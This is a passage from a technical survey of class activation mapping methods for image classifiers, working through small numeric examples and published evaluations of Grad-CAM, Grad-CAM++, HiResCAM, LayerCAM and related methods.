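Removing the final ReLU raised the error by about 15 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative cells, which they think likely belong to other classes in the image.

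The size of the increase probably also depends on how the map becomes a box. Only cells above 15% of the map's maximum are kept, and negative cells would fail that test with or without a ReLU. But if the software first rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, some negative cells can pass. Before the ReLU, the small network's cat map is [3, −1.5; −0.5, 1.5]. Rescaling turns it into roughly [1, 0; 0.22, 0.67], so the bottom-left cell exceeds the threshold even though it counts against "cat". The ReLU prevents this by setting negative cells to zero first.

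Taking absolute values lowered the error slightly but undermines class discrimination. In the small network, the channel weights become 0.75 and 0.5 for "cat" and 0.25 and 1 for "dog". The maps are then [3, 1.5; 0.5, 1.5] and [1, 3; 1, 0.5]. Both mark all four positions, and their cosine similarity is about 0.70. The error does not reflect this problem because, as Selvaraju and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper, most ImageNet images have only one class, so a map can gain by covering more of the object without being penalised for covering a second class.

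The last two rows bear on whether negative gradients carry information about class. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that they do, because the deconvnet's rule gave a poor result. However, guided backpropagation's rule also discards negative signals, and its error was slightly below the standard one. The two rules differ only in that the deconvnet also passes signals through units that were inactive in the forward pass, so the rise to 83.95% must come mainly from those units. The evidence for the claim about negative gradients is a set of example maps for "tiger cat", in which Selvaraju and colleagues saw guided backpropagation's rule reduce class discrimination.

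Averaging and taking the maximum differ by only 0.31 points, so this test gives little reason to prefer either. The argument for averaging is that it reproduces CAM, but on a pooling network the maximum would also reproduce it, because all the slopes in a channel are equal.

### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but its maps get worse at earlier layers. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this for the class "tiger cat" in VGG-16 and in AlexNet, an older and shallower network. They attribute it to early units responding to smaller image patches and detecting simpler features.

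Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which is another reason to use the last convolutional layer. A channel in an early layer may detect vertical edges, which occur on the cat, the dog and the door frame behind them. The edges on the cat may raise the cat score while those on the door frame do not, but one weight must cover them all. In VGG-16's first convolutional layer, that weight is the average of the gradients over 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, so the distinction is lost. A channel in the last convolutional layer is more likely to respond to something that occurs on only one of the animals.

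In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks, where all the feature maps have the same resolution, and changed little from one block to the next. Maps from earlier sets, which have higher resolution, did not highlight the right animal. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the same trend in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. This evidence consists of example images, without a measured error for each layer. It suggests that a user cannot get a sharper class-discriminative map simply by moving to an earlier layer.

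### The score before or after the softmax

Grad-CAM for classifiers uses the class score before the softmax. If it used the probability p^c instead, the chain rule would replace the channel weight α_k^c with

p^c (α_k^c − Σ_d p^d α_k^d).

The sum is the average weight of channel k over all classes, with each class counted according to its probability. The new weight is positive only if the channel's weight for class c exceeds this average. Suppose "ferry" and "canoe" share nearly all the probability, and a channel that responds to water has a weight of 2 for each. The bracket is then about 2 − 2 = 0, so water vanishes from the map for "ferry", which shows what favours "ferry" over its rivals. A map based on the class score would keep water because it raises the score for "ferry".

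In the small network, the choice hardly affects the map. Each class has a probability of one half, so the cat weights become 0.25 and −0.375. The resulting map is [1, 0; 0, 0.5], which is a third of the original [3, 0; 0, 1.5] and identical to it after rescaling.

The gradient is very small when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the weight equals p^c (1 − p^c) times the difference between the two original weights, and at a probability of 0.9999, p^c (1 − p^c) is about 0.0001. Rescaling can restore the brightness but may make rounding errors visible.

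Selvaraju and colleagues report no comparison of the two options for classifiers. For a network that writes captions, they used the gradient of the caption's log probability, which also depends on the scores of the other possible words. Maps for captions and for image classes are therefore computed from slightly different quantities.

Grad-CAM can locate an object even when the network gives its class almost no probability. The Grad-CAM paper shows this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" also fell to almost nothing. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked the right places.

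Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. A less impressive explanation is also possible, because a large rise in the airliner score would sharply lower the other softmax probabilities even if the cat and dog scores had barely changed. The example also shows that Grad-CAM can produce a clear map for a class even when the network assigns that class a low probability.

### Regions that count against a class

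Reversing the sign of the gradient makes Grad-CAM highlight evidence against a class. Each channel weight α_k^c becomes −α_k^c and the other steps stay the same, so the ReLU keeps exactly the cells that were negative under the original weights. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation and say that removing the concepts in the highlighted regions would make the network more confident in the class.

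For "cat" in the small network, the negated map is [0, 1.5; 0.5, 0]. Setting the top-right activation to zero raises the cat score from 8 to 11, as predicted. For "dog", the negated map is [1, 0; 0, 0.5], and the prediction holds for only one of the two marked positions. Setting the top-left activation to zero raises the dog score from 8 to 12, but setting the bottom-right activation to zero leaves it at 8.

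Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the negated maps with the photograph of the cat and the dog, but they do not test whether removing the marked regions raises confidence, so the maps are better read as suggestions about what to remove. A negated map also cannot show evidence that is missing from the picture. If the absence of stripes lowers the score for "tiger cat", the stripe channels are inactive and contribute nothing to either the original or the negated map.

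### What Guided Grad-CAM adds

A 14-by-14 map can show that the network's support for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether it lies on the stripes. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM. In their example, it shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes, but not the dog.

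Guided Grad-CAM multiplies L^c, the enlarged Grad-CAM map for class c, by G, the guided backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues found that G is almost independent of the class, so at any pixel the cat version is close to L^cat × G and the dog version is close to L^dog × G. G cancels from their ratio, leaving approximately L^cat/L^dog. The differences between the two pictures therefore come from the coarse map, and the fine lines are nearly the same in both.

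The stripes in the picture are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes, because guided backpropagation tends to bring out strong edges, including a tabby's stripes. If the Grad-CAM map for some other breed of cat covered the same animal, the product would probably show the same stripes. Because the detail comes from guided backpropagation, it also depends only weakly on the later layers, as Nie and colleagues saw when they left those layers random. The class-specific information in Guided Grad-CAM still has the resolution of the 14-by-14 grid, even though the result can look as precise as a pixel-level explanation.

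Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation. The results were similar but had more artefacts.

### Whether people can tell the classes apart

To test class discrimination with people, Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set that contained exactly two labelled categories. They made maps for 90 image-category pairs with each of four methods: the deconvnet, guided backpropagation, and the product of each with Grad-CAM. The networks were VGG-16 and AlexNet, both fine-tuned on PASCAL images. 43 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of the two categories each map depicted. Each of the 360 maps received nine ratings, for a total of 810 per method.

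Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Both figures appear in the conference and journal versions.

In a short version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues specify that workers chose between the two categories present in the photograph, so a worker who guessed would be right half the time. Guided backpropagation scored 5.56 percentage points below chance, so part of the reported gain is the rise to chance. Guided Grad-CAM scored 11.23 points above chance. If workers recognised the category in some of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and guessed on the rest, they recognised it in about 22%, because 0.22 + 0.78/2 is 0.61.

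Guided backpropagation's score below 50% could be the result of workers guessing rather than being misled by the maps. If all 810 ratings were independent, guessing would give a score within about 3.4 points of 50% in 95% of tests. But nine people looking at the same map may make the same mistake. If they always agreed, there would be only 90 independent results, and the margin would grow to about 10 points. Guided backpropagation's score lies between these two margins, so the workers may have learned nothing from its maps. Guided Grad-CAM's score is outside both margins, though only just outside the wider one.

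Selvaraju and colleagues report accuracies of 53.33% for the deconvnet alone and 61.23% for the deconvnet combined with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the deconvnet is more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation, but 53.33% is within even the narrower margin around chance. The two combined methods have the same accuracy, which fits the view that the coarse map supplies the class information whichever method adds the detail. But Selvaraju and colleagues also call Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four methods, which conflicts with a tie, so one of the two combined methods' accuracies may be a misprint.

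The workers did not see plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the test does not measure how well people read them. It also counts an answer as correct only if the worker names the category the map was made for. If a network recognised a rider partly by the horse, a faithful map for "person" would include the horse, and a worker who answered "horse" would lower the method's score.

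## How Grad-CAM++ weights positions within a feature map

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum, in which some positions count more than others. The sum is still a single weight that multiplies the whole feature map, so the position coefficients affect how bright the map is relative to the others, but not the pattern within it.

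### The complaint about Grad-CAM

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that Grad-CAM can fade objects that occupy few positions when a photograph contains several of the same class, and that its map often covers only part of the object when there is just one. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) also reports that Grad-CAM's highlighted regions are usually much smaller than the object.

Partial coverage is a fault if the map is meant to outline the object. But if a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, a faithful map covers only the head. The complaint about fading is stronger, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an example.

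Suppose three feature maps have 80 positions each, and each map responds to a different object of the same class. The objects activate 15, 4 and 2 positions, which have the value 1, and all other positions have the value 0. The gradient of the class score is 1 at every active position and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest. If the score is the sum of these activations, each of the 21 active positions adds 1 to it. A faithful map would make them equally bright, so in this case the fading misrepresents how much each position contributes to the score, as well as the objects themselves.

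The example depends on the slopes being zero wherever a feature map is inactive. In a network that CAM can handle, all the slopes in a feature map are equal, so Grad-CAM's channel weight does not depend on the footprint and the fading does not occur.

### Deriving the coefficients

Write β_ij for the coefficient of position (i, j) in feature map k. (Papers on Grad-CAM++ usually call it α, which here already stands for the channel weight.) The Grad-CAM++ channel weight is

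α_k^c = Σ_i Σ_j β_ij ReLU(∂Y^c/∂A^k_ij).

The ReLU discards negative slopes before the sum. Y^c is an increasing function of the class score y^c, which the derivation specifies later. To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues require the channel weights to reproduce Y^c:

Y^c = Σ_k α_k^c T_k, where T_k = Σ_a Σ_b A^k_ab is the total activation of map k.

Lerma and Lucas (2022) set out the remaining steps in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*. In the formulas below, Y', Y'' and Y''' are the first, second and third derivatives of Y^c with respect to A^k_ij, and T is the total for the same map.

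1. Substitute the channel weight into the equation, leave out the ReLU, and differentiate both sides with respect to A^k_ij. This gives Y' = Σ_a Σ_b β_ab ∂Y^c/∂A^k_ab + T β_ij Y''.
2. Differentiate again, which gives Y'' = 2 β_ij Y'' + T β_ij Y'''.
3. Solve for the coefficient: β_ij = Y''/(2Y'' + T Y''').

If Y^c were the class score itself, this formula would be useless for most convolutional networks. A network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is linear in pieces, so the second and third derivatives of its class score are zero almost everywhere, and β_ij would be 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by setting Y^c = exp(y^c). If g is the slope ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij, the three derivatives become exp(y^c) g, exp(y^c) g² and exp(y^c) g³. The factor exp(y^c) cancels, leaving

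β_ij = g²/(2g² + T g³) = 1/(2 + T g).

The coefficient is set to zero when g is zero. Lerma and Lucas found that most implementations use the version of this closed form with squares and cubes. It requires only the ordinary gradient that Grad-CAM already computes.

Descriptions of the method often obscure this. *MalariAI* (2026), which classifies malaria parasites in blood smears, prefers Grad-CAM++ because its "second- and third-order gradient terms" assign more accurate weights to each location. For a piecewise linear network, those terms are powers of the first-order slope and contain no information about curvature. *MalariAI* also says Grad-CAM gives too much saliency to the location with the highest gradient, but Grad-CAM spreads that gradient over the whole feature map, as it did in the small network.

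### The footprint example again

With slopes and activations of 1, a feature map with n active positions has T = n. Each active position gets a coefficient of 1/(2 + n), so the channel weight is n/(n + 2). For the maps with 15, 4 and 2 active positions, the weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. These are much closer together than Grad-CAM's weights, but the 2 in the denominator keeps them from being equal. Without it, the coefficients would be 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, and all three weights would be 1.

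The result also depends on the size of the slopes. If every active position has a slope of 0.01, the channel weight is 0.01n/(2 + 0.01n). The denominators are 2.15, 2.04 and 2.02, so the weights are nearly proportional to the footprints again. The table shows each weight relative to the largest.

| Footprint | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++, slope 1 | Grad-CAM++, slope 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
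| 4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Grad-CAM++ therefore evens out the footprints only when T g is large compared with 2. In a network that ends in global average pooling, T g is what the channel adds to the class score. If 512 channels add up to a score of 20, the average channel contributes about 0.04, far too little for the correction to have much effect.

### Objections to the derivation

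Lerma and Lucas begin with the requirement that the channel weights reproduce Y^c. This gives one equation for each class, but the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy the equation. Almost any pattern of coefficients satisfies it after multiplication by a suitable constant.

The derivation obtains a unique answer by treating the coefficients as constants during differentiation, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with respect to x while holding α constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct answer, α = x.

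Even with constant coefficients, step 1 leaves out terms because it keeps only the effect of an activation on its own slope. Changing one activation can also alter the slope at every other position, in every feature map, and the corrected formula in Lerma and Lucas's appendix includes these cross-derivatives. With Y^c = exp(y^c), the cross-derivative for two positions with slopes g and h is exp(y^c) g h. In the footprint example, every active position has a slope of 1, so each missing cross-derivative between active positions is as large as the derivative that step 1 keeps.

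The coefficients also need not satisfy the equation from which they were derived. Differentiating twice removes any linear part of Y^c, so adding a linear function of the activations to Y^c leaves the coefficients unchanged, and they cannot satisfy the equation both before and after the addition. The equation also fails in the footprint example, where the weighted totals add up to 15 × 15/17 + 4 × 4/6 + 2 × 2/4, or about 16.9, which makes the right-hand side about 16.9 times the left. Dividing all the coefficients by 16.9 would fix this without changing the displayed map, but a similar division would make almost any other set of coefficients satisfy the equation too.

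The scale of the exponential is another arbitrary choice. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow Y^c to be any smooth increasing function of the class score, so exp(λy^c) would be just as legitimate for any positive λ. The coefficient would then be 1/(2 + λT g). In the footprint example with slopes of 1, setting λ = 100 makes the three weights equal to within 1%, while λ = 0.01 brings back nearly the full 7.5-fold difference. The amount of correction for footprint therefore depends on λ, which Grad-CAM++ fixes at 1 without a stated reason.

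### Coefficients near one half

Lerma and Lucas also measured the coefficients, since a method with a faulty derivation can still work. For one image, T g in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. They then ran the network on 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. After excluding zeros and outliers, they found that the coefficients again clustered around one half.

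If every coefficient is one half, the channel weight is half the sum of the positive slopes. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor of one half, so the result is Grad-CAM with a ReLU applied to each slope before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+.

This undermines the original argument for the method. With constant coefficients, the weights in the footprint example are 15/2, 4/2 and 2/2, so the largest is still 7.5 times the smallest, as in Grad-CAM. No slope in the example is negative, so Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM give identical maps. The example therefore cannot explain any advantage that Grad-CAM++ gets from discarding negative slopes.

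Lerma and Lucas tested their claim of equivalence by multiplying each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions with low values, and feeding the result to the network. To compare two methods, they divided the output probability for the first by that for the second and took the geometric mean of these ratios over the images, so a value above 1 favours the first method. They used the 4,219 images for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They computed the maps from gradients taken either before or after the softmax.

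| Comparison | Before the softmax | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Keeping only positive slopes accounts for most of the gain. On a logarithmic scale, where successive ratios add up, it provides 0.15 of the 0.21 gain before the softmax and 0.22 of the 0.24 gain after it.

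The equivalence is only approximate. Before the softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ had a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.41. With 4,219 images, the standard error is about 0.006, so the small average advantage is unlikely to be chance. Results varied a good deal between images, with ratios from about 0.70 to 1.60 within one standard deviation of the mean.

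One possible reason is that the coefficients left out as outliers include those of influential channels. A channel with T g = 2 gets a coefficient of 1/4, which halves its weight relative to channels with small contributions. After the softmax, the standard deviation fell to 0.11. This fits the formula, because the softmax shrinks the slopes when the network is confident, and smaller slopes bring the coefficients closer to 1/2.

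Lerma and Lucas give strong evidence that the coefficients make little difference on average in VGG-16, but weaker evidence for the general equivalence in their title. VGG-16 is the only network they tested, and they call for comparisons on other networks and datasets. Two methods can also produce different maps despite similar average scores, and the paper shows the maps side by side for only one picture.

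### Unstable coefficients

The denominator in the closed form, 2 + T g, can come close to zero, which makes the coefficient very large in magnitude. Lerma and Lucas found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241 over the ImageNetV2 images, and they see no reason why a position should become so important when T g is near −2.

However, in many convolutional networks these extreme values cannot affect the heatmap. If the feature maps come after a ReLU, T is never negative, so T g can approach −2 only when the slope g is negative. The ReLU in the channel weight sets negative slopes to zero, so the coefficient is multiplied by zero. For positive slopes the denominator is at least 2, so the coefficient lies between 0 and one half.

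This protection depends on how the software computes the denominator. *gradcam plus plus pytorch*, an implementation on GitHub, multiplies each activation A^k_ab by the cube of the slope at its own position, then adds up the results. The published formula instead multiplies the total activation by the cube of the slope at the position being weighted. The two agree when every active position has the same slope, as in the footprint example, but not in general. Suppose a feature map has two active positions, with activations of 1 and 2.99 and slopes of 1 and −1. The published formula gives the position with the positive slope a coefficient of 1/(2 + 3.99), or about 0.17. In the GitHub version, the denominator is 2 + 1 − 2.99 = 0.01, so the coefficient is about 100. If the activation of 2.99 rises to 3, the denominator becomes zero, the code replaces it with 1, and the coefficient drops to 1.

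The protection also fails if feature maps contain negative values, as they can in vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information from different patches through a mechanism called attention. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much maps changed under small changes to the input, using 1,000 images and eight networks. A lower score means a more stable map:

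| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.273 | 0.189 |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| MaxViT-S (attention in local blocks and across a global grid) | 0.289 | 1.740 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention across the whole image) | 1.939 | 17.176 |

A few images dominate the last figure. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. On MaxViT-S, it produced no defined map for 78 of the 100 images.

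Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to a denominator near zero. They argue that when every patch can influence every other, the third-derivative term sums many contributions of varying sign and can cancel the second-derivative term. The difference between Swin-B and the two networks with global attention fits this explanation. However, most implementations use a closed form without these higher derivatives, so there the cancellation would have to come from T g approaching −2.

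### What discarding negative slopes does

According to Lerma and Lucas, the Grad-CAM++ paper reports that performance drops significantly when the method also uses negative slopes. This result supports using the ReLU, but it is also expected under the equivalence argument, because if the coefficients are all near one half, removing the ReLU turns Grad-CAM++ back into something close to Grad-CAM.

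In a network that ends in global average pooling, keeping only the positive slopes removes every channel with a negative weight for the class and leaves the other weights unchanged. The final ReLU then has no effect because no cell can be negative. The map is nonzero wherever any supporting channel is active, even where opposing channels would have outweighed it.

Discarding negative signals can make the map cover more of an object, but it can also mark the wrong object. Suppose a fur channel has an activation of 3 on both the cat and the dog, and a weight of 1 for "cat". A muzzle channel has an activation of 2 on the dog only, and a weight of −2 for "cat". Grad-CAM gives the cat a value of 3 and the dog 3 − 4 = −1, which the final ReLU sets to zero. Grad-CAM+ drops the muzzle channel and gives both animals a value of 3. Grad-CAM++ would also mark them equally, because its coefficients can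 only rescale the fur channel. Guided backpropagation also weakens class discrimination by discarding negative signals, but Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ do so within a single layer.

Lerma and Lucas justify the positive-only rule with the intuition that negative slopes belong to units that respond to another class. But in this example, such a unit is what keeps the dog out of the cat map. Their test compares maps for one class in each image, so a map would not score worse for marking a second animal.

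### Later comparisons

Several later results favour Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM on some measures. Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae*, trained a network with two convolutional layers to recognise simulated signals from collapsing stars. They measured average drop, the percentage by which the class score falls when the network is given only the highlighted parts of the input. Lower is better, and the average drop was 17.58% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.70% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, did better than both, at 9.61%. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ maps were more stable than Grad-CAM maps in the test by Nishankar and colleagues, but a smaller share of their total value lay on the object (51%, against 58% for Grad-CAM).

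Neither team included Grad-CAM with positive slopes, so their results don't establish whether the coefficients contributed anything. The same problem can go unnoticed in other comparisons, because some software, as Lerma and Lucas found, applies the positive-only rule but still calls the method Grad-CAM. In *gradcam plus plus pytorch*, the ordinary Grad-CAM code includes that rule as a disabled line below the standard average. A researcher whose "Grad-CAM" already discards negative slopes may find little difference from Grad-CAM++, even where the standard version would differ clearly.

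Recent papers still give the original explanation for Grad-CAM++'s performance. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes another CAM-type method, says higher-order derivative terms improve the localisation of Grad-CAM++. *Cluster-CAM* also emphasises the higher-order factor. Its formula for the channel weight omits the ReLU on the slopes, the step that accounted for most of the gain in Lerma and Lucas's test.

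## Whether highlighted positions are the ones the network used

A position in a feature map should receive no heat for a class if it cannot affect that class's score. This requirement is weaker than faithfulness, since even a blank map meets it. Grad-CAM can violate it because it applies one weight per channel to every position. In the small network, its cat map is [3, 0; 0, 1.5], so the bottom-right position receives half the maximum heat, although both cat weights at that position are zero.

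Draelos and Carin trace the problem to Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each feature map. Multiplying a feature map by one number preserves its pattern of relative values or, if the number is negative, inverts it. The network may use an activation in one corner and ignore an equal activation in another, but both have the same value in the weighted map.

### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin propose instead, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own slope and then adds up the channels:

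H_ij = Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) A^k_ij.

For "cat" in the small network, A1 contributes [12, 0; 0, 0] and A2 contributes [0, −3; −1, 0]. The HiResCAM map is therefore [12, −3; −1, 0], which sums to 8, the cat score. The Grad-CAM map sums to 2.5 before its ReLU. HiResCAM also sets negative values to zero for display, which leaves heat only at the top left.

The match with the score holds for any network in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a network computes

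y^c = b + Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k w^k_ij A^k_ij,

where w^k_ij is the weight for class c on one activation and b is the bias. The slope of the score with respect to that activation is w^k_ij, so H_ij = Σ_k w^k_ij A^k_ij. These are the terms that the network itself adds up, grouped by position. The whole map sums to y^c − b, and setting every channel at one position to zero lowers the score by exactly H_ij. Without its top-left activations, for example, the small network's cat score would fall by 12, from 8 to −4.

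Draelos and Carin claim no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, like VGG-16, or for maps from earlier layers. A position that can never affect the score still gets no heat there, because its slope is zero. But H_ij need not equal the effect of removing a position. Suppose two positions have activations a and b, and the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). If both activations are 1, the score is 1 and a small change to either doesn't affect it, so both slopes are zero. HiResCAM therefore gives neither position any heat, although removing both would reduce the score to 0.

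In networks that apply global average pooling to the chosen feature maps, all the slopes in a channel are equal, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among these networks. Their criticism of Grad-CAM therefore doesn't apply to the last convolutional layer of many widely used classifiers.

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) compared the two methods on MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, and found that they produced very similar maps. It attributes the similarity to the small size of the network's final feature maps, which are 7 by 7. But the two methods still disagree on the small network, whose feature maps are only 2 by 2. A likelier reason is that MobileNetV2 normally pools its feature maps before classifying.

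### How far the two maps differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because the methods can differ on such networks. They fine-tuned both networks on 7,087 PASCAL VOC images with image-level labels and tested them on 1,449 others.

They first measured the Euclidean distance between each map and the true contributions of the positions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by definition, because its map is the list of true contributions.

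Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by a map and an annotated mask divided by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% on the DenseNet variant, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject this measure as a test of explanations because a classifier may use the background.

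They conclude from HiResCAM's low overlap that both classifiers relied partly on background or on other objects. The overlap alone does not establish this, since a classifier that used only part of each object would also produce low overlap.

Draelos and Carin also asked 42 crowd workers to compare the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 16 of the 20 classes and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. People therefore often judged Grad-CAM more focused on the object, even though it represented these networks' calculations less accurately than HiResCAM.

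Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might conclude that the network had used the wrong organ.

### LayerCAM and shallower layers

LayerCAM also gives each position its own weight, but it discards negative slopes. Its value at a position is

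L_ij = Σ_k ReLU(∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) A^k_ij,

for feature maps taken after a ReLU. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps that locate objects more precisely than the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer allows. They therefore compute maps at several layers and combine them. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, the shallow layers supply fine detail and the deep layers supply evidence about the class.

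Separate weights for each position help in shallow layers, where a single channel may detect vertical edges on both a cat and a door frame. Suppose the channel's activation is 1 at two positions on each object. The slopes are 0.5 on the cat and −0.5 on the door frame, so they average to zero and Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. LayerCAM gives 0.5 to each position on the cat and zero to those on the door frame.

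HiResCAM would give the same result after its ReLU. The two methods differ when channels have gradients of opposite sign at the same position, as the fur and muzzle channels did on the dog in the Grad-CAM++ example. In HiResCAM, the muzzle channel's negative contribution outweighs the fur channel's positive one there, but LayerCAM drops the negative contribution and marks the dog.

Discarding negative slopes is riskier where the slopes are noisy. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) reports that shattered gradients make gradient-based maps noisy at intermediate layers, and it takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead. Without negative slopes to cancel them, random positive slopes add up, as in the earlier example with 100 units per filter, so their total would be much the same for every class. A sharp LayerCAM map from a shallow layer may therefore partly show where the layer is active,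 whichever class the user chose.

Jiang and colleagues tested LayerCAM on object localisation and segmentation and report that its maps were more effective and reliable than those of existing methods. Maps score well on those tasks by covering the object, so the results can't show whether the extra detail marks evidence the network used.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

An observer usually doesn't know which positions a trained network ignores. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, solved this by building networks that could not use the lower part of an image. (Other tests also plant or remove evidence in this way.)

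They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one fully connected layer. The fully connected weights on the lower half of every pooled map are zero, and all other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least

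((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖.

Here h by w is the size of the feature maps, h′ by w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the patch beneath the position. The bound is positive wherever that patch is not completely black, even in the half that cannot affect the score.

Symmetry explains why the expected value is positive. Reversing the sign of every fully connected weight reverses the sign of every channel weight, and therefore of the weighted sum at each position. Both versions of the network are equally likely, so the sum is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, which makes the average positive. In any one untrained network, a given position in the unused half therefore has about an even chance of getting no heat.

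Training could in principle remove the problem, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed the last max-pooling layer, which left 14 by 14 feature maps before the first fully connected layer. They fixed that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of every map at zero, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

The region of the image that cannot affect the output is smaller, because the top five rows of the feature maps also depend on pixels further down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back and found that the output does not depend on the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, which they call the dead zone. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. They attribute the small loss to objects usually being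 centred in ImageNet images.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each with an animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This left a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another and cropped the results.

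The score is the length of the vector of heat values in the dead zone, as a percentage of the length of the vector for the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | Source of the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Slope at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Output when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
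| Ablation-CAM | Change in score when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average slope | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Slopes averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive slopes | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that give a high class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern of variation, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

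Every method that uses a single weight per channel highlighted positions in the dead zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure each feature map's effect on the output directly, which avoids problems with gradients, but they still apply one weight to each whole map. The differences among the four methods from Score-CAM to XGrad-CAM are small compared with their reported spreads of about 9 to 13 points. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map.

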